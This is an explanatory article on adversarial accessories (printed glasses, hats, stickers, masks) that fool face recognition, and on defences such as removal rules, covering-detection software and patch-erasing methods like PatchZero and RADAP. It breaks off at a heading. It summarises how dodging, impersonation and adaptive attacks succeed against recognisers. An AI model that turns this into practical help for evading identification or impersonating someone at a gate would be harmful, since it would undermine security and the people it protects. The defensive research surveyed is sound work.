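# Defences against adversarial glasses, hats and masks in face recognition

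## What is an adversarial accessory, and what must a defence achieve?

An adversarial accessory is a worn object, such as a pair of glasses, a hat or a face mask, with a pattern computed to make a face recognition system either fail to recognise the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. The pattern exploits the way recognition software processes images, and a bystander may notice only a gaudy pair of frames. An ordinary disguise, such as a false beard, instead hides the face from both people and software.

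Research on adversarial accessories largely began in 2016, when *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, described printed glasses that fooled several recognition networks. Other groups followed with hats, stickers, masks and 3D-printed face coverings. Because phones, banks, office doors and surveillance cameras use face recognition, researchers have also proposed defences. A guard can ask people to remove accessories. Developers can add software to try to erase the accessory from the image, or a separate detector to raise an alarm. They can also train the system on attacked images, or try to prove that no small pattern can change its output. Operators can add sensors and staff.

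### How a system recognises a face

Face recognition has five steps. Software first finds the face in the camera image. It then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, the recogniser, turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that compactly represents the face. The system compares this embedding with one or more embeddings stored when people enrolled. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match.

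Training shapes the recogniser so that two photographs of one person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people do not. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, list among the field's standard measures. For two embeddings a and b it is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

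The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a door system stores only the embedding of one employee, Anna, and compares every visitor with it. The scores below are invented.

| Visitor | Score against Anna | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna in good light | 0.74 | match | match |
| Anna in poor light | 0.48 | match | no match (false rejection) |
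| Anna's cousin | 0.52 | match (false acceptance) | no match |
| Boris, a stranger | 0.12 | no match | no match |
| Anna in adversarial glasses | 0.50 | match | no match (dodging works) |
| Boris in adversarial glasses | 0.55 | match (impersonation works) | no match |

The lower threshold lets the cousin in, and the higher one shuts Anna out on a dark morning, so no threshold avoids both mistakes with these scores. The last two rows add the attacks. In dodging, the wearer wants to avoid being recognised as herself, so the pattern must lower her score. In impersonation, the wearer wants to pass for a chosen other person, so the pattern must raise that person's score. Raising the threshold stops Boris but lets Anna's dodging succeed, so an operator cannot stop both attacks by adjusting the threshold.

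Real thresholds vary just as much. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) reports that the threshold for ArcFace, a leading public recogniser, rises from 0.328 to 0.823 on one standard test as the tolerated rate of false acceptance falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. A stricter threshold can also reject many more genuine images. In the 2016 glasses study by Sharif and colleagues, one network accepted 92% of genuine images at a threshold that let through 0.4% of impostors who made no special effort. Raising the threshold until none of these impostors passed cut the acceptance of genuine images to 41%.

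Whether impersonation or dodging matters more depends on the task. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Impersonation is the danger there, because a dodger only locks herself out. A watchlist search compares each passing face with many stored ones, and anyone on the list has a reason to dodge. Searches also need stricter thresholds, because each comparison is another chance of a false match. At one false match per 10,000 independent comparisons, a list of 1,000 people would wrongly flag about one in ten innocent passers-by. The stricter threshold makes dodging easier, because the accessory doesn't have to lower the similarity score as far.

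Recognisers also differ in whom they can name. Many research systems are classifiers that assign probabilities to a fixed list of names and must be retrained to add a person. Modern systems compare embeddings and can enrol a new person by storing an embedding of a single photograph. To dodge a fixed-list classifier that has no threshold, the wearer only needs another name on the list to get a higher probability than her own. To dodge a system that compares embeddings, she has to bring the score for her own entry below the threshold.

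### What the printed glasses achieved

Attack results depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he has the network's design and weights, so he can calculate how each colour change affects the score. In a black-box attack, he sees at most the system's outputs. He may then compute the pattern against a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one, which researchers call transfer. Most of the glasses experiments were white-box.

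In the 2016 tests by Sharif and colleagues, three of the researchers wore glasses with printed fronts in a room without outside windows and faced two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. All three dodged recognition in at least 80% of images, although one needed larger frames against the 10-person network. Impersonation rates varied more widely. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in 16%. With a sensible threshold, these rates fell to 48% and zero. The paper points out that without a threshold, an attacker who succeeds only one time in six could still get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. The team also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, as a black box, using only digital images. All four chosen impersonations worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending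 on the pair, so capping the number of queries would do little to stop such an attack unless the cap were very low.

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) replaced the 2016 method with a second neural network that generates patterns resembling real eyewear. Three members of the team again wore the glasses, this time against four networks. Two used the VGG design and two the smaller OpenFace design, with one version of each covering 10 identities and the other 143. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera under a ceiling light, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads a little. The researchers classified about 75 video frames per attack. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of frames and impersonation in about 70%. Under the same conditions, the 2016 method succeeded in 67% of frames for dodging and 31%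 for impersonation.

Those averages are shares of video frames rather than of people, and a camera that records someone for a minute collects many frames. Dodging succeeded in at least 81% of frames in every case. Impersonation success ranged from 3% to 100%. When a target proved too hard, the researchers drew another at random, up to four in all, so the 70% average describes an attacker with some freedom to choose the victim. In four of the twelve pairings of wearer and network, no frame cleared the threshold for a confident match. Lighting mattered less than might be expected, with averages of 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation at brightness levels from a dim corridor to a well-lit shop. The attack also worked even though training had included harmless glasses, and in digital tests a detector attached to the VGG networks did not stop it.

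In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues also tested whether different people could use the same patterns. They computed glasses from photographs of 100 of the 143 people and pasted them digitally onto photographs of the other 43. With ten patterns to choose from, 92% of these unseen people dodged the VGG network and 94% dodged the OpenFace one. Nobody wore physical glasses, and each person supplied only one test image. The researchers also chose the ten patterns from a larger pool by their success on the test images, so the percentages are more an upper limit than a prediction. Even so, the result suggests that someone could compute a small set of patterns and distribute it to wearers who have neither technical skill nor a personal design.

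Transfer between networks was weaker. Of the physical frames that dodged a VGG network, 44 to 52% also dodged the OpenFace network of the same size. In the opposite direction, 20 to 28% transferred.

### How far the threat reaches modern recognisers

The networks in the glasses studies were small by current standards. ArcFace and similar recognisers compare embeddings and are trained on millions of images of tens of thousands of people. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* that the early glasses fail against such recognisers. They credit that finding to Komkov and Petiushko, who do describe the glasses' targets as "previous generation" models but experiment mainly with a hat.

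The hat worked against ArcFace in a test with ten people, including children. In most cases, its computed paper sticker cut the similarity between the wearer and their stored image by more than 0.5, and only one person's score stayed above 0.2. Zheng and colleagues then tested stickers on the forehead, also with ten people and ArcFace. Dodging stickers lowered the average score against the wearer's own image from 0.92 to 0.31. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the hat method, the average was 0.38, a weaker result than in the original hat test.

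Impersonation stickers raised the average score against the chosen victim from 0.09 to 0.30. The dodging and impersonation averages both fall just under 0.328, the loosest of the ArcFace thresholds above, so at any threshold in that range the average dodger goes unrecognised and the average impersonator is rejected. However, one dodger still scored 0.51, and the best impersonator reached 0.46, which only a lax system would accept. For modern recognisers, the white-box evidence is therefore much stronger for dodging than for impersonation.

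Newer attacks need less knowledge of the system they target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents a physical patch, found by black-box search, that deceives a current recogniser in front of a camera and transfers to a different model. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates dodging against commercial face recognition cameras by displaying the pattern on a phone screen, without access to the cameras' software. Infrared cameras are also vulnerable. Attacks designed for visible light transfer poorly to them, but *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) cites earlier work that printed glasses specifically for near-infrared systems, though these glasses look conspicuous to people.

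In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test with human subjects, using face paint. They computed patterns of stripes and chevrons, simulated them against ten recognisers, and then took 1,120 photographs of 20 people. The patterns worked well against convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs, but unevenly against transformers, the newer one. The simulations overstated the effect on real faces. Even in simulation, patterns computed for one network worked unevenly on others. One chevron pattern cut its target network's accuracy to 0.6% but left another network at 58%.

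Attacks designed on a computer generally weaken in front of a real camera. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) note in *Face De-Identification* that early patches lost much of their effect when captured through real lenses and sensors and then compressed, and that methods which model the whole capture process have narrowed the gap. One such method produces a 3D-printed face covering that, according to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing checks, though it requires specialised printing and a careful fit. *Ghost Attack* (2026) also evades both kinds of check, by placing a reflected image between the face and the camera. It deceived five open-source recognisers and three algorithms for presentation attack detection, which check that a live, undisguised face is before the camera.

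These results show that better recognisers can still be fooled, though the attacks used phone screens, face paint and reflections rather than accessories, and succeeded in a laboratory rather than against a system in use. The 97% figure from 2019 can't be applied to a system on sale today, because it comes from small networks whose internals the attackers knew.

### Why defences against faint noise do not fit

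Much of the early work on protecting neural networks addressed a different attack, in which the attacker changes every pixel of an image by too little for people to notice. The attacked image is x + δ, where x is the original and no entry of δ may exceed a small limit ε. A defence against this attack aims to keep the network's answer stable for every δ within the limit.

An accessory breaks the limit and obeys another one. Wang and colleagues write the attacked image as

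x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here M is a mask that equals 1 where the accessory covers the face and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern. The attacker can choose any colour for the pixels inside the mask but cannot change those outside it. Researchers call such a region an adversarial patch. The 2016 glasses covered about 6.5% of the aligned image, or about 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels.

Physical attackers have good reason to use strong colours in a small area, because these survive printing and scanning. When Sharif and colleagues let an attack alter the whole face digitally, it succeeded with an average change of 1.7 colour levels per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have obscured such a small change.

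The 2019 paper shows that attacks succeed more often when the colours of the glasses can change freely. On digital images, the researchers limited each colour change within the glasses to 12% of the full range. Dodging then succeeded in 37 to 85% of attempts, depending on the network, and impersonation in at most 13%. Without that limit, the 2016 method dodged every time and impersonated in at least 88% of attempts. A defence that works against limited changes may therefore offer no protection against an attack that turns a black pixel bright yellow. Sharif and colleagues made this point about the strongest training methods and guarantees of the time, which covered only specific types of change, such as those with a cap on each pixel.

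The patch model also leaves more than nine-tenths of the image genuine, which the defender can use. It overstates the attacker's control, since real accessories bend, catch shadows and can be printed only in a limited range of colours. A defence that holds in the model should therefore hold against a real object of the same size and position. The same can't be assumed for a larger object, such as a face mask, which covers far more of the face than a pair of frames.

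### What counts as a successful defence

A face recognition system has three acceptable responses to someone wearing an adversarial accessory. It can give the right answer despite the pattern, refuse to answer, or raise an alarm. Their value depends on the setting. At an office door, a refusal is enough because the impersonator stays outside and an honest employee can type a code. In a watchlist search, a refusal that nobody follows up lets the dodger avoid identification. An alarm is useful only if staff respond to it, and false alarms inconvenience honest people who wear unusual glasses.

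The basic measure of an attack is its success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. What the rate means depends on how success is defined. Komkov and Petiushko did not report one because it depends on the threshold, and gave similarity scores instead. Other papers variously count frames, images or people, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Evaluations need to measure a defence's side effects as well as its protection. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images, shows whether a defence harms ordinary users. For components that label an input as attacked or normal, the corresponding measure is the false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that they flag as attacked. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the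 system both classifies correctly and has a certificate for. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that any harmful patch within the limits will trigger an alarm, although the system may not recover the right answer.

Without a proof that a defence works, the evidence for it is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. A defence that stops earlier adversarial glasses may fail against glasses designed with that defence in mind, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A low attack success rate is weak evidence until someone has seriously tried an adaptive attack.

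## How far does a rule to remove glasses, hats and masks protect a system?

The simplest defence is to have people take the accessory off. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, the first version of their 2019 paper on computer-generated glasses, wrote that they had taken steps to notify the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. As an interim measure, they suggested that the agency require people to remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition. They left technical defences to future work.

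Removal works because it takes away the surface that carries the pattern. In the patch model, M is 0 everywhere on a bare face, so the attacked image is identical to the original. This holds for every recogniser, including those with undiscovered weaknesses, and the operator doesn't have to retrain anything. To get round the rule, an attacker has to use something other than a removable object or find a way to keep the object on.

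The rule has to cover all glasses, because people are poor at picking out the adversarial ones. Sharif and colleagues showed 353 people in the United States pictures of ten real and ten attack designs and asked which were real. Participants marked the real designs as real 60% of the time and the newly generated ones 47% of the time. They marked patterns made for physical attacks as real 43% of the time, but the most convincing tenth of those patterns passed as real at least 60% of the time. The pictures were flat and all the frames had the same shape, so we can't infer from the study how a guard would react to the printed object on someone's face. The results suggest, though, that a rule against only "suspicious" glasses would miss many of the dangerous ones.

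### Checkpoints and gates

At a staffed checkpoint, an officer can see the accessory, ask the traveller to remove it and stop the process until they comply. TSA already matches faces in front of an officer. Its CAT-2 scanner photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the one on their identity document. Airports International's *TSA unveils new tech at Norfolk* describes an officer verifying the traveller after the machine has confirmed the match. NewsNation's *Can you decline to have your photo taken at a TSA checkpoint?* reports that 259 airports have these scanners, citing a TSA spokesperson.

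TSA describes the face matching as voluntary. Travellers who decline before presenting their identification keep their place in the queue, according to *Secure Skies*, a page from the airline trade association Airlines for America. Someone who only wants to avoid the software can therefore decline and doesn't need special glasses. The accessory matters more to a traveller who carries another person's document and needs a false match. A removal rule would make that attack much harder, provided the officer applies it to everyone and keeps checking travellers whatever the scanner's result.

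Staff can also control how people face the camera. In the physical tests by Sharif and colleagues, a wearer who tilted her head up or down by 12 degrees was about twice as likely to succeed as one who faced the camera directly. The researchers therefore advised operators to place cameras at face level.

The main drawback of the rule at a checkpoint is the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane handles one traveller every ten seconds, and that taking off a hat and glasses adds five seconds for each person. The lane would then handle four travellers a minute instead of six. This matters because speed is one of the reasons for using face recognition. TSA presents its PreCheck Touchless ID lanes, which verify enrolled travellers with a quick photo, as the fastest way to check identity, and Airlines for America says that the system can more than double the number of travellers a checkpoint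 processes. An operator could save time by asking only travellers who are wearing something on the head or face to remove it.

An unattended gate or office door has nobody to ask people to remove their accessories. A sign or screen can display the rule, but an attacker will ignore it, so the gate needs software that detects coverings and blocks entry until they are removed. If the software misses a pair of glasses, nobody is there to notice them. If it wrongly detects a covering on a bare face, an honest visitor needs another way in, such as a code or a call to staff. Automated border gates are partly supervised, because one officer may watch several gates and deal with the travellers whom the machines reject. That officer can enforce a removal rule on rejected travellers, but a successful impersonator passes through the gate without reaching the officer's desk.

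### Photographs that people supply themselves

The US State Department's *Passport Photos* requires applicants to take off all eyeglasses, hats, head coverings, face coverings and medical masks, but lets them keep jewellery and facial piercings that do not hide the face. It allows exceptions with paperwork. An applicant who can't remove glasses for medical reasons must send a signed note from a doctor, and a medical head covering needs a doctor's statement. Someone who wears a religious head covering must submit a signed statement that it is religious attire worn daily in public.

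An exempt head covering must leave the full face visible, cast no shadow on it, and be of one colour, without patterns or small holes. These conditions happen to leave an attacker almost nowhere to put a computed adversarial pattern, so the exemption weakens security only slightly. The medical exemption for glasses is looser, because the guidance sets no comparable limit on the colour or pattern of the frames. An examiner who receives a doctor's note still has to decide whether the frames are acceptable.

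The US ban on glasses in passport photos is fairly recent. An archived US government page, *Frequently Asked Questions*, shows that in 2012 applicants could still wear their everyday glasses if reflections did not obscure the eyes. *Important Passport Photo Requirements*, from Henderson County's passport office, dates the change to 1 November 2016. Rules also differ between countries. According to PhotoGov, a commercial photo service, the United Kingdom bars glasses without a medical need, while Canada accepts prescription glasses if the eyes are clear. PhotoGov attributes the British rule to glare, shadows and distortion, which interfere with automated processing even without an attack.

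These rules protect the stored photograph, which a system compares with later images. This protection is useful because a pattern in the stored photograph could affect every comparison. But the rules don't cover glasses that someone wears in front of a live camera years later, so an operator needs a removal rule both at enrolment and at each later check.

Remote enrolment makes the rule harder to enforce because no official sees the person, only an image. For online passport renewal, the State Department accepts uploaded photographs, including ones taken on a mobile device, and applies the same removal rule with the same kinds of exemption. Unacceptable photos of all kinds are the most common reason the department puts passport applications on hold, so people evidently make many mistakes even with detailed instructions. Holding an application works when a renewal can wait, but a bank that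 opens accounts through a phone app wants to answer within minutes and is more likely to leave the decision to software.

Enrolment by phone also lets an attacker practise in private, changing the light, the angle and the glasses until the app accepts an image. At a checkpoint, each failure happens in front of an officer. The app can limit attempts and send repeated failures to a person for review. It also needs liveness checks to establish that a live face is in front of the camera.

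### Software that looks for coverings

Where no staff are present, an image-quality check can enforce the rule. ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face image quality, defines separate measures for covered eyes, a covered mouth, other obstructions of the face and head coverings. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published OFIQ, open-source software that implements the standard. An operator can run such software on each photograph and ask for a new one when a score is too low.

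The usual method begins with a neural network that labels each pixel as covered or uncovered. The software then looks at one region of the face, such as the area around the eyes, and works out how much of it remains visible. A simple score has the form

visibility = 100 × (1 − covered pixels in the region / all pixels in the region)

If a face mask covers 1,900 of the 2,000 pixels in the mouth region, the score is 5, and an operator using any reasonable threshold would reject the image. The rim of a pair of glasses might cover only 150 of the 1,500 pixels in the eye region. The score is then 90, so an operator who rejects scores below 80 would let the glasses through.

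A quality check tests whether enough of the face is visible for recognition, so it may accept someone wearing clear lenses in a patterned frame. To enforce a ban on glasses, the software has to detect the glasses themselves, including frames with unusual colours and shapes that may be rare in its training data. A stricter quality threshold would catch more frames but would also reject more people with heavy fringes or deep shadows around the eyes.

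An automatic check for glasses, hats and masks is itself a model and makes errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) listed the performance of image-quality algorithms among its ongoing benchmarks, alongside those for recognition. An average error rate on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how well the check works against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can look for a pattern that the check labels as skin and the recogniser matches to someone else. The check therefore helps most against careless users and unprepared attackers. The main advantage of physical removal is that it does not depend on any model, and an unattended gate that relies on the check loses that advantage.

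### What bare faces cost, and whether masks can stay on

For many people, removal is more than an inconvenience. Those with poor eyesight may be unable to read a screen without their glasses. Having to take off a religious head covering in a public queue can be a serious intrusion, and brings little benefit if the covering is plain and leaves the face clear. Medical masks protect their wearers and the people around them. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers* reported an argument made during the pandemic by Arun Vemury of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that recognition through masks could reduce risks for travellers and for airport staff, who would no longer have to ask everyone to remove their masks.

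Whether operators can let people keep their masks on depends first on how well recognisers cope with ordinary masks. NIST (2020) tested this in July 2020 by digitally adding masks to photographs of travellers at US borders and comparing them with unmasked application photographs. The test used 6.2 million images of a million people and 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. According to NIST, even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%. The effect of masks varied greatly between algorithms. In slides from October 2020, NIST reported that failures to verify a person rose from 0.4% to 2.4% in one case and from 1% to 43% in another.

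Developers soon adapted their algorithms to masks. In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported on 65 newer algorithms, bringing the total to 152. At a threshold that let through no more than 1 in 100,000 impostors, the most accurate algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people wearing the largest mask tested, which hid around 70% of the face. Some otherwise competitive algorithms still failed on 10 to 40% of masked images.

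The most recent figures are much better. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of December 2023, covers 263 algorithms. The best algorithm on masked faces failed to recognise the right person in 0.60% of comparisons, and the best on unmasked faces failed in 0.13%, at a false match rate that Neurotechnology gives as one in a million. The mask variants and thresholds differ from those behind the 5% figure, so the difference between the two results is not an exact measure of progress. Neurotechnology also has a commercial interest in the ranking, in which it placed third for masked faces. Even so, an ordinary mask now rarely defeats the best software when the wearer cooperates.

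In the same tests, Ngan and colleagues found that a mask on the live image alone usually reduced false matches slightly, by a factor of less than two. A plain mask gives an impostor no particular help because it hides information, which tends to lower the wearer's similarity to everyone, including herself. An adversarial pattern adds misleading information, and its maker can design it to make the wearer match a chosen person.

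The size of a covering is a poor guide to the danger it poses. The adversarial glasses hid much less of the face than a mask does, yet their wearers evaded recognition in nearly all video frames, though only against small networks. Good results with plain masks therefore don't show how a system will handle patterned ones. Ngan and colleagues tested masks in solid white, light blue, red and black. They explicitly excluded patterned masks, which they thought might make it harder for software to locate the face, and did not study the effect of glasses.

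One finding supports strict rules at enrolment. When both the stored image and the live image showed a mask, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. A system designed to accept 1 impostor in 100,000 would then accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, even without an attack. An operator who lets people keep masks on at a gate should still require a bare face in the stored photograph. Two algorithms avoided the problem, so its size depends on the product.

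An operator could also ask people to pull their masks below the nose for a moment. Ngan and colleagues tested this position because an operator might reasonably ask for it. A mask below the nose multiplied the typical newer algorithm's failures by about 6 compared with a bare face, while a mask in the usual position multiplied them by about 20 and one that reached almost to the eyes by about 30. Lowering the mask also leaves less room for a pattern, though still some, and gives up part of the mask's medical benefit. An operator could instead accept only plain masks, as the passport rule does for head coverings, or hand out masks at the entrance. The colour of a plain mask also matters a little, since many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones. NIST did not know why.

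Tests with real people show worse results than tests with digital masks. Biometric Update reported that a 2020 DHS trial combined 6 camera systems with 13 matching systems and tested them on 582 volunteers in simulated airport conditions. According to Biometric Update (2021), masks cut the median combination's success rate from 93% to 77%, though the best combination still recognised 96% of masked volunteers. In the following year's trial, three quarters of the errors arose when the camera took the photograph, before any matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. NIST's tests start from finished photographs, so they miss much of this difficulty.

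Performance also differed by race. In the 2020 trial, 32 of 60 systems captured and matched at least 95% of white volunteers without masks, but only 22 did so for Black volunteers. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that masks widened racial differences even among the better systems. In this respect, letting everyone keep a mask on can be less fair than asking everyone to take it off. Ngan and colleagues point out that people whom the system rejects can correct a bad pose or expression, but trying again may not help when the algorithm itself handles masks badly.

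### Street cameras and face-covering laws

A removal rule is weakest in the street. Passers-by have not asked for access to anything, so the operator has no service to refuse them, and only the law can require them to uncover their faces. Many do not know that a camera is comparing their faces with a watchlist. Cameras above head height also see faces at an angle, and the tests with tilted heads suggest that this may help the wearer of adversarial glasses.

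A French law of October 2010 forbids clothing that conceals the face in public places, with fines of up to 150 euros. Its exceptions include coverings that other laws require or permit, and coverings worn for health or professional reasons or as part of sports, festivals, or artistic or traditional events. Switzerland's national ban took effect in January 2025, with fines of up to 1,000 francs. It exempts places of worship and allows coverings for reasons such as health, safety, weather and local custom.

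In England and Wales, which have no general ban on face coverings, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police order people to remove items they wear wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Police can use this power only in an area and during a period authorised by a more senior officer. The power is closer to the checkpoint rule than a general ban is, because an officer then looks at the uncovered face, but it covers few streets at any given time.

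All three laws concern concealment from people, so they are poorly suited to adversarial accessories. Printed glasses leave the face visible to a police officer, who has little reason to think the wearer is hiding it. An ordinary hat does not conceal the face either. A patterned medical mask could come under the health exemptions, which depend on why someone wears a mask, not on its design. Police would also have to notice the accessory and stop the wearer. The camera operator sees at most an unrecognised face among many, and without an alarm from the software, an officer has no reason to single it out.

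### What remains after removal

Some attacks need no accessory, such as the face paint tested by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, which staff can't easily ask travellers to wash off. A rule against heavy, patterned make-up might be practical at a border but would be hard to justify at an office entrance. Permanent changes to a face can also make a stored photograph less reliable. The State Department asks people to apply for a new passport after adding or removing many large facial piercings or tattoos, though its concern is whether the old photograph still identifies them.

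Other make-up is meant to keep the software from finding a face at all. Sharif and colleagues mention two early methods, heavy make-up and glasses that emit light to blind the camera, and judge both conspicuous. A failure to find a face is obvious at a checkpoint, where a person is standing in front of the machine, but it can go unnoticed in the street, where the software moves on to the next face. A removal rule would cover the light-emitting glasses but not the make-up.

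Stickers can be removed, and an officer would probably notice the coloured forehead patches that Zheng and colleagues tested. But the rule has to mention stickers, because someone wearing one could otherwise comply by taking off only her hat and glasses. A rule to remove anything attached to the face would cover more attacks, but it would need an exemption for plasters and medical dressings.

Light is harder to regulate because a projector can put a pattern on bare skin without touching the person. To defend against the reflections in *Ghost Attack* and the phone screens in *From Pixels to Reality*, the operator has to control the space around the person as well as what they wear. Staff at a checkpoint can keep other screens, lamps and reflective objects out of the camera's view, but a bank that enrols customers by phone can't do this in their homes.

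## Can software erase an accessory from the image before recognition?

When people can't be made to take off an accessory, software can try to remove it from the photograph. Usually, a locator first marks the pixels that seem to belong to an attack. An eraser then overwrites them, either with a plain colour (blanking) or with a plausible piece of face made by an image generator (repainting), and the recogniser works on the cleaned image. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes this approach as a prevailing defence against physical attacks. An operator can often put such software in front of an existing system without retraining the recogniser.

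In the patch model, the locator receives only the attacked image x′ and has to guess the mask M. If its guess is M̂ and the eraser fills the marked area with a colour c, the cleaned image is

x̂ = (1 − M̂) · x′ + M̂ · c

When the guess is exactly right, nothing of the pattern p remains in x̂, so the attacker has no more influence than someone wearing a plain strip of colour c in the same place.

The locator can miss some of the accessory's pixels, which leaves part of the pattern in the image, or mark pixels of the face, which removes real facial detail. Even a perfect locator can't recover the skin behind an opaque frame. Blanking the accessory leaves a hole that the recogniser may not have been trained to handle, and repainting fills the hole with details that don't come from the wearer.

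### Blanking with PatchZero

Xu, Xiao and colleagues built *PatchZero*, a blanking defence for photographs and videos of all kinds. A neural network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The software labels every pixel above 50% as patch and widens the labelled area slightly, because the network sometimes misses pixels at the border. It then overwrites the area with the average colour of the dataset and passes the image to the unchanged classifier.

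In an adaptive attack, the same pattern has to both mislead the classifier and escape the locator. The 50% cut-off hinders the attacker, because a small colour change usually alters no label and so doesn't show which changes would help. A standard adaptive attack, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), avoids this problem by replacing the cut-off with a smooth curve when calculating the next change. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the locator in two stages, first on ordinary attacks against the classifier alone, and then on adaptive attacks that they recomputed at every training step against the latest version of the locator.

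PatchZero was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with patches covering 2% of each image. Accuracy on images without patches stayed at about 81.5%. One attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 14%. PatchZero restored it to 76%, but only to 55% when the attacker knew about the defence. A second attack cut accuracy to 9%, and PatchZero restored it to 77%, or 70% when the attacker knew about the defence. Locating every patch perfectly would have given about 81% in both cases, so the losses to informed attackers come mainly from errors in locating the patch, not from blanking it out.

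Xu and colleagues observed that missing even 1% of a patch's pixels, especially at the border, can lower accuracy. On satellite images, the locator found 99.8% of the patch pixels in ordinary attacks and 98.8% in adaptive ones. For glasses that cover 3,260 pixels, as in the 2016 study, those rates would leave about 7 and 39 pixels in place respectively. Xu and colleagues also found that the locator misses patches that resemble the background, and that blanking fails when the patch covers the main object, however good the labels are. The second problem is relevant to glasses because they always cover part of the face.

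PatchZero's own tests did not include face recognition, but *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tested it against attacks on 100 pairs of identities, using simulated 3D heads built from celebrity photographs. Without a defence, most of the white-box attacks succeeded almost every time. With PatchZero, two of four ordinary white-box impersonation attacks succeeded in about 5% of cases, and the other two in 46% and 59%. When the attacks used BPDA, impersonation succeeded in 90% of cases and dodging in 89%.

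These results come from a paper that promotes a rival defence. The paper lists a version of PatchZero with adversarial training separately, so the 90% may describe a locator that had not been through the second training stage. Against the version with that training, BPDA attacks succeeded less often, at 61% for impersonation and 69% for dodging, but in the paper's worst-case test both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. PatchZero's partial resistance on ImageNet therefore did not carry over to faces.

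### RADAP and the effect of a coarse grid

In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) designed a blanking defence specifically for face recognition. Unlike PatchZero, it also changes the recogniser, which they trained on faces with randomly shaped holes so that it learned to recognise a face with part missing. They then computed attack patches in similarly irregular shapes and trained a locator to find them, penalising mistakes along the edges more heavily.

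The last component is a grid that divides the 112 × 112 label map into 64 squares, each 14 pixels wide. If the locator has labelled more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the software blanks the whole square. Otherwise it ignores the labels there. Hiding half of the pattern from the locator therefore does not help the attacker, because the other half is still enough for the software to blank the square.

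The main tests used photographs of 100 people from the VGGFace2 dataset and a small recogniser, MobileFaceNet. The table gives the share of images that the hole-trained recogniser identified correctly when the attacker tried to avoid being identified.

| Area of the attack | No erasing | Blanking, ordinary attack | Blanking with grid, ordinary attack | Blanking, adaptive attack | Blanking with grid, adaptive attack |
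|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0% | 91.4% | 84.7% | 16.5% | 82.9% |
| Sticker | 0.3% | 92.6% | 91.3% | 71.9% | 91.2% |
| Respirator mask | 0% | 87.5% | 83.6% | 4.6% | 81.8% |

Without the grid, an attacker who knew the defence reduced accuracy with glasses from 91.4% to 16.5%, but the same kind of attack had little effect with the grid in place. The grid itself lowers accuracy, by nearly seven points for glasses (the gap between the second and third columns), because it also blanks genuine pixels around the frames.

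RADAP was 94.0% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary recogniser. The erasing did not cause this gain, because the recogniser trained on images with holes reached 94.1% without the eraser.

The locator was trained only on dodging attacks against MobileFaceNet, but the defence worked about as well against impersonation and with three other recognisers. Liu and colleagues also tested it on systems that compare embeddings, using LFW, a standard set of photographs of public figures. With the threshold set to accept 1 in 1,000 impostors, five recognisers with the full defence accepted 98 to 99.5% of genuine pairs without an attack and 73 to 98% under attack with glasses. The three weakest results came from versions of MobileFaceNet, a model designed for phones.

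The adaptive test was much narrower. It covered only dodging, against one recogniser with a fixed list of 100 people. It did not cover impersonation or systems that compare embeddings. The paper describes a smooth replacement for the locator's cut-off but mentions none for the grid's threshold, so a stronger adaptive attack may exist. By default, the attacks could change each colour value by at most 30% of its range. Looser colour limits made the 2019 glasses more effective but might also make an attack easier to locate. All the patches were digital, so the tests leave out shadows, print errors and camera noise.

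### Repainting with a diffusion model

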